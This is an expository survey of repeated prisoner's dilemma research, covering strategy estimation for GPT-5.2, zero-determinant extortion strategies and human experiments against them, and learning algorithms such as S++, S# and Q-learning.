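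Anwar and Georgalos encountered this problem with GPT-5.2. They estimated that the model played tit-for-tat 90% of the time when participants could not communicate with it. In a group that could chat with it before each game, the estimate fell to 47%, with 43% for grim trigger. In a third group, which could chat before every round, it was 64%, with no grim trigger. The model opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games in every group, but it faced defection less often in the groups with chat. Only rounds that follow a defection in the same game can distinguish the candidate strategies, and these made up 46.5% of all rounds without chat and about 16% with it. Anwar and Georgalos therefore interpret the estimates as descriptions of what happened in those games, not as evidence that GPT-5.2 switched strategy.

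Even a record with many defections can suggest the wrong strategy. Anwar and Georgalos report that when GPT-5.2 punished a defection in games without chat, it often kept punishing until the game ended, and they compare this with the unforgiving GPT-4 of 2023. But a tit-for-tat player also defects to the end if the other side never returns to cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos estimate grim trigger's share in those games at less than 8%, so the long punishments may be due more to people who kept defecting than to an unforgiving strategy.

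In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants tried to work out the rule behind a series of prisoner's dilemma choices. When several rules fitted equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes defection. People observing a machine that has only ever cooperated may likewise assume it would retaliate against defection, even though nobody has tested this.

### Preferences behind the choices

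A machine that cooperates in a repeated game may do so because its goal gives weight to the other side's points, or only because defection would bring retaliation. Economists distinguish these explanations with revealed-preference tests, which infer which preferences could explain a set of choices. The distinction is easier to make when the other side cannot respond, because the threat of retaliation then cannot explain cooperation.

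The researcher first checks whether the choices fit any stable set of preferences. Suppose each option gives points to the system and to another player, in that order. The system chooses (30, 30) over (37, 0), then (37, 0) over (20, 45), and then (20, 45) over (30, 30). No ranking of the three options can produce this circle. An occasional circle may be a mistake, but a system that often chooses this way has no stable preferences to infer.

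If the choices are consistent, the researcher can estimate how much weight the system gives to the other side's points. In a simple model, an option's value is the system's own points plus w times the other side's points. Choosing (30, 30) over (37, 0) means that 30 + 30w is at least 37, so w is at least 0.23. Choosing (40, 0) over (30, 30) means that w is at most 0.33. Further choices narrow the range until either w is known closely or no single value fits. Preferences can be stable even if no single value fits, as when a system always prefers equal results.

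Scripted opponents can also help distinguish people's motives. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against one of two kinds of program. Against either kind, people earned the most money by cooperating in every round, but doing so against one kind left them with far less than the program. Someone who cared only about money would learn to cooperate equally with both. People cooperated more with the other kind, which shared the gains, so money alone can't explain their choices.

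According to Anwar and Georgalos, Autor, Caplin, Martin and Marx have applied revealed-preference tests to language models to check whether the models' choices satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice. It is harder to say whose preferences such a test reveals with a language model than with a person. The model cannot exchange its points for anything, so they matter only as far as its training and the prompt make them matter. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tells each model to maximise its total points over 100 rounds. A model that gave no weight to the other player's points might just be following that instruction.

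### Comparison with people

Researchers can also have people and machines play the same game and compare the results, without needing a theory of what either should do. They have to compare the whole distribution of results, not just the average. If half of a group always cooperates and the other half always defects, the group's average cooperation rate is 50%. A model that cooperates at random half the time has the same average, even though it doesn't behave like anyone in the group.

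Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson compared language models with people in 2024, using models that newer ones have since replaced. Anwar and Georgalos cite this work as finding that the models cooperated substantially more than people did and that the models' strategies varied less. A model can therefore represent a human population poorly even when its typical choice is common among people.

The human figures also have to come from a comparable game. Affonso compares the models' cooperation rates with an average of about 37% for people in the prisoner's dilemma, but that average comes from single-round games, and the models mostly played ten rounds. Affonso's comparison for the last round is fairer because the human figure of 10% to 20% comes from repeated games with a known end, like those the models played.

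*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares models with people under two conditions. In the first, the model plays the same opponent throughout. In the second, the opponent keeps changing and the model doesn't see any opponent's history. A player can punish a defector only in the first condition, so a human-like model should reproduce both the level of human cooperation in each condition and the difference between them.

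### Limits of the estimates

Strategy frequency estimation can only detect rules that are on its list of candidates. Adding win-stay, lose-shift to the four candidates in the worked example lowers the probability of tit-for-tat from 89% to 81%, even though the record of choices is the same. If the true rule is missing, the shares still add up to 1, and the method assigns them to the candidates that fit most closely. A high estimated error rate is one sign of this. For GPT-5.2 the rate was only 2% to 3%, so the six candidates described its play well in the situations that arose.

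Some rules depend on factors that the usual lists of candidate rules leave out, such as the round number. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Suppose a machine cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Counting its choices gives an 89% chance of cooperating after both players cooperated (CC). That looks like a cooperative rule with occasional random errors, even though the one defection is entirely predictable. Plotting cooperation round by round reveals the pattern, as does adding a rule with a planned final defection to the list.

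Estimates from different studies may also not be comparable. Anwar and Georgalos's shares add up to 1 for each group. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applies a version of the method to language models, but it scores each rule separately between 0 and 1. These scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of players follow the rule.

Even a proper share is hard to interpret when all the players are copies of one model. For people, a 64% share for tit-for-tat means that about 64 in 100 follow it. For GPT-5.2, it could mean that the model follows different rules in different games, or only that the data were not enough to identify one rule. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) treats repeated runs of a model as the machine equivalent of a human sample. The runs vary because of temperature, a setting that controls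 how random the model's replies are. According to the paper, a model set to zero temperature gives the same reply every time. A thousand runs can therefore measure one model's behaviour under one prompt very precisely, but they are not a thousand independent individuals, and they provide little evidence about other models.

Engel and colleagues also built alter_ego, free software that lets researchers put language models into experiments with human participants. It works with oTree, a program that many economists use to run experiments, so a person can play against a model on the same screens as against another person. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the description of the game strongly affected how models played against each other. The effect was weaker and took a different form when models played against people. A strategy estimated from games between models may therefore not hold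 with a human partner, even in the laboratory.

An estimate also does not carry over to the next version of a system. Affonso found that Google's Gemini Flash models cooperated 8% of the time in version 2.0 and 57% in version 3. A firm that lets its supplier update the software automatically would need to repeat the scripted tests after each update.

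## Fixed strategies played against people

Researchers who write a machine's rule themselves don't have to infer it, so they can concentrate on how people respond. Some of the most informative experiments of this kind use rules discovered by William Press, a computer scientist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some memory-one strategies let one player of a repeated prisoner's dilemma force an unfair division of the points. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple rule could do this.

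### Fixing the relation between two scores

These rules are the zero-determinant strategies, and the linear relation they force holds whatever the other player does. The extortionate kind enforces

machine's payoff − P = χ × (person's payoff − P)

P is what each player gets when both defect, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the machine earns three points above P for every point the person earns above P. The person can influence how far above P they both score, but not this ratio.

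In their proof, Press and Dyson write the players' average payoffs using determinants, which are numbers calculated from a square table of other numbers. One column of each table depends only on the machine's strategy. The machine can choose that column so that the determinant for a particular combination of payoffs is zero, which makes the combination itself zero.

A shorter argument leads to the same result. Define the change after each round as the machine's chance of cooperating next minus what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If it has just cooperated and will cooperate again with a chance of 9/13, the change is −4/13. Because the chance of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, these changes must average close to zero over a long game, whoever the opponent is. A designer can make the change after each outcome proportional to the machine's surplus minus three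 times the person's surplus. That difference must then also average zero, so the machine's surplus is three times the person's.

The table applies this to the most common payoffs in the literature, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each outcome lists the machine's move first.

| Outcome | Machine's surplus | Person's surplus | Machine's − 3 × person's | Change (divided by 13) | Machine's chance of cooperating next |
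|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/13 | 9/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 | 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by a number larger than 13 would enforce the same relation, but a smaller number would require a negative chance of cooperating after CD.

The relation is exact only in an endless game. In a game of M rounds, the changes can add up to at most 1, so the machine's expected surplus differs from three times the person's by no more than 13/M points per round. This limit is 0.22 points for 60 rounds and 0.03 for 500, though luck adds some variation in any single game. A longer memory doesn't help the person either. Press and Dyson show that for any strategy with a longer memory, there is one that uses only the previous round and produces the same average scores against this machine.

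### Extortion and generosity in numbers

If a person cooperates in every round against this extortionate program, the share x of rounds in which the program cooperates satisfies x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The person gets 3 points in seven rounds out of eleven and nothing in the other four, an average of 1.91. The program gets 3 points in those seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 3.73. Its surplus over P is 2.73, three times the person's 0.91.

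A person who always defects gets 1 point per round, because the program opens with defection and never cooperates after the person has defected. A person who plays tit-for-tat ends up with 1 point per round too. They defect whenever the program has just defected, and once both defect in the same round, which takes three or four rounds on average, neither cooperates again. To earn 1.91 points per round, the person has to keep cooperating even when the program has just defected.

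As the program gets greedier (as χ increases), its best possible score rises toward a limit of 4.33, while the person's falls toward 1, which the person could get by always defecting. When χ = 1, the two scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the rules that enforce this.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix the person's score at any value between P and R. For instance, a machine that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD holds the person to an average of exactly 2 points. If the person always cooperates, the machine cooperates two thirds of the time, and the person gets 2/3 × 3 = 2. If the person always defects, the machine cooperates a quarter of the time, and the person gets 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. A machine cannot fix its own score in this way.

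The generous counterpart of extortion replaces P with R, the payoff for mutual cooperation:

R − machine's payoff = χ × (R − person's payoff)

Both players get R if the person always cooperates. If the person defects, the machine bears most of the loss. With χ = 3 and the same payoffs, one such rule opens with cooperation and then cooperates with probabilities of 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11.

| Program (χ = 3) | Person always cooperates: machine, person | Person always defects: machine, person |
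|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generous | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.69, 2.23 |

A person who always cooperates earns 0.91 more points per round than one who never does when playing the extortionate program, and 0.77 more when playing the generous one. Someone who cares only about their own points should therefore cooperate fully with both, and the extortionate program should earn more than the generous one.

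Press and Dyson expected this from what they call an evolutionary player, who adopts whatever raises their own score without thinking about the opponent. A player who thinks the opponent might change its strategy has a reason to resist. For that player, the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing loses points now but may bring a better offer later. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to the other player, however, refusing cannot bring a better offer.

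### Sixty rounds with an unidentified partner

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these predictions on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, with each point worth 10 euro cents. Sixteen students faced each of the two strong programs from the table above (χ = 3), and 14 faced each of two milder programs (χ = 1.5), one extortionate and one generous. Hilbe and colleagues did not tell the students what they were playing against or how long the game would last.

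The extortionate programs outscored the people they played against, as the theory predicts. The strongly extortionate program averaged 1.92 points per round, while its student opponents averaged about 1.28, judging from their total earnings. But full cooperation would have earned the program 3.73, almost twice as much. The strongly generous program averaged 2.37 points, less than its opponents' roughly 2.80 but more than either extortionate program. The mildly extortionate program averaged 2.08 and the mildly generous one 2.35. The generous programs together earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

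The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, a change that could be due to chance. In those last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

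Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. When people reduced their cooperation with the strongly extortionate program by ten percentage points, they lost about 1.1 cents per round, and the program lost 2.9. This ratio results largely from the program's own rule, which ties three points of its surplus to each point of the person's, so a person who gives up one point reduces the program's surplus by about three. With a larger extortion factor, the person gives up even less for each point the program loses.

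### Longer games and a disclosed program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the students in Germany had too little time to learn and might have thought they were playing against a person. They repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, using the two strong programs and the same payoffs. Half of the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Within each half, some were told that they faced a fixed computer program, and the others only that they faced a "fixed opponent". With two programs, two game lengths and two descriptions of the opponent, there were eight groups of 32.

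| Rounds | Program disclosed? | Which program earned more? | Cooperation with the extortionate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long games with a disclosed program. In those games it averaged 2.94 points per round, 30% more than the 2.26 for generosity, and in half of its games it averaged more than the 3 points that constant mutual cooperation earns. People cooperated at similar rates with the extortionate program (68.4%) and the generous one (64.5%). Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and the program averaged 3.13 points per round in the last 60.

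In an earlier report on these long, disclosed games, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) found that people averaged 1.70 points against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. The table lists these scores beside those for the strong programs in the German experiment, converted from cents to points.

| Experiment | Program | People | Machine's points per round | Person's points per round |
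|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 60 rounds, not disclosed | Extortionate | 16 | 1.92 | about 1.28 |
| Germany, 60 rounds, not disclosed | Generous | 16 | 2.37 | about 2.80 |
| China, 500 rounds, disclosed | Extortionate | 32 | 2.94 | 1.70 |
| China, 500 rounds, disclosed | Generous | 32 | 2.26 | 2.75 |

Even where extortion raised the machine's score, by 0.68 points per round, it lowered the person's by 1.04, so their combined score fell from 5.01 to 4.65.

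### Why the two experiments disagree

The students' country and the laboratory are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the German pattern with short games and an undisclosed program. Neither long games nor disclosure was enough alone. In 500 undisclosed rounds, people had plenty of time to learn, yet they cooperated less and less with the extortionate program. In 60 disclosed rounds, they still cooperated more with the generous program, although the two programs' scores did not differ significantly. With 32 people in each group, the score comparison could have missed a modest difference.

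Learning probably explains part of the effect of game length, because the benefit of cooperating is hard to notice. Xu and colleagues calculated that after mutual cooperation with the extortionate program, cooperating again earns a person an average of 2.08 points in the next round, while defecting earns 3.77. Defecting also earns more on average after every other outcome. To see the benefit of cooperating, a person has to notice that they score higher in rounds after they cooperated than in rounds after they defected, and the program's random choices obscure this pattern. In the long, disclosed games, cooperation kept rising for about half of the 500 rounds.

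But length also changes what people expect. Participants in the long games knew they would play more than 500 rounds, and cooperation in the long and short games already differed during the first 60 rounds. Extra experience cannot have caused that difference, because nobody had gained any yet. People may have been more willing to invest in cooperation at the start of a long game. To isolate learning, researchers could give everyone the same long game and vary how much practice or explanation people receive beforehand.

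Hilbe and colleagues argue that slow learning cannot explain their result, because the extortionate and generous programs were equally complex and rewarded cooperation about equally. However, the benefit of cooperating is harder to see with the extortionate program. A person who cooperates steadily soon gets 3 points in every round with the generous program, but gets nothing in 36% of rounds, in no regular pattern, with the extortionate one.

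Hilbe and colleagues prefer fairness as the explanation, and over half of their participants reported that a wish for equality had affected their choices. McAvoy and colleagues' reanalysis of the German data already counted against a purely selfish explanation. They also simulated learners who care about both equal scores and high joint scores. Like the real participants, these learners did not learn to cooperate fully with the extortionate program. People facing either strong program cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% of the time with the extortionate one. The gap was smaller with the mild programs, which divide the points less unequally.

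People who copied their partner's last move would produce much the same pattern, even if they didn't care about fairness. The German participants cooperated in 81% of rounds after their partner had cooperated and in 22% of the other rounds. As the tit-for-tat example shows, copying leads to mutual defection with an extortionate program and to lasting mutual cooperation with the generous one. Calling the refusals punishment also assumes that people knew they were giving up money, which their choices alone cannot show.

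Telling people that their partner was a program could have weakened either motive, because they may see no reason to be fair to a program, or may stop copying a partner that has no feelings to hurt. In the long games where people were told, they cooperated in 61% of rounds after the extortionate program had defected, far more often than the German participants did after a defection. McAvoy and colleagues cite the effect of disclosure as support for the fairness explanation. They state that the difference in cooperation disappears once people know their partner is a computer, but it disappeared only in the long games.

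Disclosure also gave people reason to think that resistance was probably useless, because a fixed program will not make a better offer. That could explain why cooperation rose even among people who disliked the unequal division as much as before. Wang and colleagues leave open whether playing against a computer is the same as playing against a human with a fixed strategy. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the program's points will be paid to another person, and others that a human partner has committed to a rule in advance. People should resist in both cases if they care most about fairness, but give in if they resist only to get a better offer.

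### Bonuses for winning and unequal power

In both experiments, the researchers chose extortion for the machine. In later studies, researchers had people play against each other to see when they would choose extortion themselves, so the results apply to machines only indirectly.

A machine's owner may care about more than its score in the game. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 51 pairs of German students play 49 rounds with the payoffs of the 2014 experiment. Fifteen pairs played without a bonus. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in the remaining 18, either player could win it. The bonus was large, since constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player €14.70.

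Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% in both versions with it. When only one player could win the bonus, ten of the 18 chosen players earned at least 10% more than their partners. Becks and Milinski found players who behaved much like extortioners in both bonus versions. These players earned less from the game than the generous players in the version without a bonus, and came out ahead only when the bonus was added. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, partners also gave extortioners poor ratings as people to play with again.

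Becks and Milinski selected the extortioners partly by their winning margin, so these players would be expected to beat their partners. Their strategies also only roughly matched the mathematical definition of extortion. The drop in cooperation is stronger evidence, because the experimenters decided who could win a bonus. A company that rewards its pricing or bargaining software for beating rivals, rather than for its profit, would create a similar incentive.

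Power can make extortion profitable without any bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) studied 167 students in groups. In each group, a central player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, the central player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting. In the other 17 groups, the central player could not replace anyone.

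Thirteen of the 29 central players with this option became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. Players counted as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for those partners. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game in each round, while the other central players with this option earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of non-extortioners. Central players replaced partners 51% of the time when those partners had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, and 17% of the time when they had cooperated more.

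The experimenters randomly assigned the power to replace partners, so the difference between the versions shows that this power encouraged extortion. It is less certain that extortion caused the 5-cent advantage, because players chose whether to extort, and those with compliant partners may have found it easier. Even the extortioners earned less than the 30 cents they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

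In the experiments with programs, by contrast, neither side could leave. Wang and colleagues point out that people can avoid extortion in this kind of game only if they can quit. A supplier with other customers could stop dealing with an extortionate purchasing program, but a supplier who depends on one large buyer is more like the replaceable partners in the German groups.

Extortion can also fail when both sides are free to choose their strategies. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts cause cooperation to break down.

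Resistance can be worthwhile if the extortioner adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) describe "unbending" strategies. An extortioner that maximises its own payoff does best against them by offering an equal division. This result is theoretical and depends on the extortioner being able to change its strategy. A supplier who resists a fixed program loses income every month and gets no better terms unless somebody at the firm notices the lost profit and rewrites the rule.

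## Algorithms that learn during the interaction

Unlike a fixed program, a learning program changes its own rule in response to results, so a supplier who resists it might get better terms without anyone intervening. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, record the rewards and repeat the actions that brought high rewards. These programs often don't end up cooperating, even though they seek the highest reward and mutual cooperation brings more than mutual defection.

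### Why seeking reward is not enough

A program can learn the best response to a partner whose behaviour stays the same, but people adapt too. Suppose a program is playing the game from the first example, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, and tries defecting while the person is still cooperating. It earns 37 points instead of 30 and records defection as the better action. The person then stops cooperating, and the next time the program cooperates, it earns 0. Both lessons were correct when the program learned them, but together they lead to mutual defection. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) attributes the short-sighted play of many standard learning methods partly to this mutual adaptation. Some theoretical work avoids the problem by having the players take turns learning, so that each learns while the other's strategy stays fixed.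 *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) studies the case in which both learn at once.

The game also has several stable outcomes, and learners can settle on a poor one. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the conditions under which two learners can both settle on a given memory-one rule. Grim trigger requires δ to be above 0.35, the threshold from the first example. Win-stay, lose-shift requires T + P < 2R and δ > (T − R)/(R − P), which is about 0.54 with the same payoffs. At δ = 0.8 both rules are stable, but so is always defect. If both programs always defect, neither gains by switching, because a program that cooperates alone earns 0 points instead of 17.

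Learning also takes time. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, ranked 17th by average score in games of 100 and 1,000 rounds, and 7th in games of 50,000. A company that orders from a supplier once a month would take 83 years to complete 1,000 rounds.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

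S++, which the computer scientist Jacob Crandall introduced in 2014, learns much faster because it only has to learn which of a set of strategies to use. It computes these strategies before play from a description of the game that includes both players' payoffs.

S++ first looks for plans that the two players could follow together. Each plan maximises ω × (S++'s points) + (1 − ω) × (partner's points), for some weight ω between 0 and 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight of 0.5 produces mutual cooperation, while a weight of 0.9 produces a plan in which the partner cooperates and S++ defects. Alternating between these two plans gives S++ an average of 4 points and the partner 1.5. It selects five plans that range from equal to very unequal, in either player's favour.

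Each plan yields two candidate strategies. One follows the plan, and the other also punishes a partner who departs from it. The version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people added three more candidates, for a total of 13. These three include a strategy that maximises its worst-case payoff and a simple learner that responds to the partner's past behaviour. The full set contains always cooperate, generous tit-for-tat and strategies that resemble the extortionate ones of Press and Dyson.

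S++ chooses among the candidates with the help of an aspiration level, a number that represents the average payoff per round it expects to achieve. It considers only candidates that could bring at least that much if the partner went along. It follows one of them for m rounds, then keeps it if the payoffs met the aspiration level, and may try another if they did not. After those m rounds it also updates the level:

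new level = λ^m × old level + (1 − λ^m) × average payoff over the m rounds

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 makes the level change slowly. Payoffs below the level bring it down, so strategies with modest payoffs become eligible only after those with higher potential payoffs have failed.

### What happens after a defection

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level is 2.8, λ = 0.9 and m = 3. S++ is following the strategy that offers mutual cooperation and punishes defection, and the partner defects three times in a row.

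| Round | Partner | S++ | S++'s points | Partner's total since defecting | Partner's total if both had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | D | D | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The punishment lasts until the partner has earned less than they would have by cooperating. That happens in round 3, so the program cooperates again in round 4. A partner who cooperates again in round 2 gets 0 points in that round, for a total of 5 instead of 6, so the punishment ends one round earlier. Under grim trigger, the punishment would never end for either partner.

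The program averaged 0.67 points over the three rounds, so its new aspiration level is 0.729 × 2.8 + 0.271 × 0.67 ≈ 2.22. Mutual cooperation, worth 3 points, and the unequal plan, worth 4, both still qualify. Since 0.67 is below the aspiration level, the program may switch to the unequal plan. If it keeps making the same offer and the partner answers with the same three defections twice more, the level falls to 1.80 and then 1.49. Once the level reaches 1.49, the program can also consider the plan that gives it 1.5 points and the partner 4.

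S++ therefore does not always play fairly or cooperate. Crandall and colleagues had it play Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. Against a copy of itself, it first tried to get the larger share and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. Against Bully, a program that always tries to get the larger share, it learned to yield. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the candidate strategies S++ chooses from quickly learns to defect in every round against a partner who always cooperates.

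### Adding talk

S# (pronounced "S sharp") is S++ with cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly change either player's payoff. At the start of each round, both players can send phrases from a fixed list before seeing what the other has sent. The list has 19 phrases, according to *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the 2018 study.

Most learning programs store what they have learned as numbers that are hard to put into words. S++'s candidates are easier to describe because each of the main ones consists of a proposed plan and, in some cases, a punishment. In the example above, S# would begin with messages that propose mutual cooperation and threaten to punish a partner who defects. After the first defection, it would send a complaint and announce the punishment. During the punishment, its messages would express pleasure in the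 partner's losses. Afterwards, they would express forgiveness and propose cooperation again. S# also sends praise when a partner cooperates.

The partner's messages also affect what S# does. If the partner proposes a plan that could meet the aspiration level, S# considers only candidates that fit the plan. A dishonest partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# acts on a partner's proposals less often as the partner breaks more of them. It also stops sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

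### The experiments of 2018

Crandall and colleagues first had the 25 algorithms play each other in two-player, two-action games, which have 144 distinct structures. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average score, worst-case score and survival in simulated evolution. S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games.

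Crandall and colleagues then tested S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds. S++ and people cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. "Cooperation" here means reaching the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone.

In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game against each other and against S#. The interface hid the partner's identity, so the results do not show how people treat a learning program they know is a machine. Neither human pairs nor human-S# pairs cooperated often without talk, but talk doubled mutual cooperation in both. Two copies of S# cooperated without talk about as often as the other pairs did with talk, and talk made their cooperation far more consistent.

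S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Even so, participants' ratings of their partner's intelligence, clarity and usefulness did not differ significantly between S# and human partners. Many could not tell whether their partner was S# or a person. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed moderate differences.

Crandall and colleagues traced the advantage of program pairs over pairs of people to loyalty and honesty. After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S# usually kept cooperating, while many people defected and almost always ended up worse off. S# also usually did what it had announced, because its messages came from the strategy it was about to follow, but a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of people would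 have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of programs.

That estimate relies on the strong assumption that all other behaviour stays the same. People might take advantage of a partner who never defects first, or they might trust that partner more and cooperate sooner. Two copies of S# also have the same candidate strategies and phrases, which probably makes it easier for them to agree on a plan.

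### Strategy and learning power

Algorithms that minimise regret, the core method of champion poker programs, did poorly in the comparison of 25 algorithms. Poker rewards a player for beating the other side, whereas most of these games also reward finding an arrangement that suits both. To see which parts of S++ mattered, Crandall and colleagues combined different methods of choosing a strategy with a full or a simplified set of candidates. The table gives each combination's average rank among the 25 algorithms, where 1 is best.

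| Method of choosing | Full set of strategies | Simplified set |
|---|---|---|
| S++ (aspiration level) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE (mostly repeats what has worked best, sometimes explores) | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 17.2 | 20.9 |

All three methods learn from experience, and each did better with the full set, but even with that set the choice of method made a difference of 16 places. The aspiration rule makes S++ wait for a good arrangement and then stay with it, so the table supports the claim that strategic disposition matters separately from the ability to learn.

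The experiments with people support the same conclusion. Cooperation between S# and people doubled when they could talk, although S# learned from payoffs in the same way in both conditions (without talk, it is identical to S++). Anwar and Georgalos also found much more cooperation when people could chat freely with GPT-5.2. However, talk both told people what S# planned and gave S# information about what people wanted, and the final S# experiment cannot separate these effects. In an earlier experiment, a version of S# that sent messages but ignored its partner's still earned much more with people than it did without messages.

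That earlier experiment used a game in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. If both settle for an easy equal split, each gets 18 points. One player can instead collect a set worth 40 and leave the other with 10, and if they swap roles every round, each averages 25. Swapping roles earns more but is risky, because the player who accepts 10 points first may never get the 40.

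Whiting and colleagues used a block game of this kind to investigate why S# often fails with people when neither side can talk. Twenty human pairs played 15 rounds each. The ten pairs who could not communicate never took turns in this way and mostly settled for the equal split, earning $0.67 per person per round, compared with $1.08 for pairs who could speak freely. Pairs of S# programs often learned to take turns even without communicating, and almost never settled for the equal split. S# starts with a high aspiration level, which rules out the safe option until more profitable ones have failed. The program was good at finding the most profitable arrangement, but people wanted a safer one, and mixed pairs of people and robots running S# frequently failed to cooperate when they could not communicate.

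S++ and S# also have the partner's payoffs from the start, an advantage that many real programs lack. A purchasing program, for example, rarely has data on its supplier's costs, and without that data it could not calculate how long a punishment must last to make short deliveries unprofitable.

### Learning from nothing but reward

Q-learning starts with no ready-made strategies. With a memory of one round, it keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Each number estimates the total future payoff from taking that action, with later rounds counting for less. After every round, the program updates the number for the action it has just taken:

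new value = (1 − η) × old value + η × (payoff + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how much weight recent results get. Suppose η = 0.15, δ = 0.9, the payoff for mutual cooperation is 40, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is 300. If both players cooperate again, the new value is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.9 × 300) = 301.5. Steady cooperation would eventually bring this value close to 400. The program usually takes the action with the higher value, but it sometimes explores by picking one at random, less often as time goes on.

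In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of these programs with pairs of people in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They varied δ and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. For each combination they trained 1,000 pairs of programs, stopping when neither program had changed its rule for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants, who each played at most about 15 games. The table shows how often programs and people cooperated, with the programs' rate first.

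| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| δ = 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0.4%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| δ = 0.9 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| δ = 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

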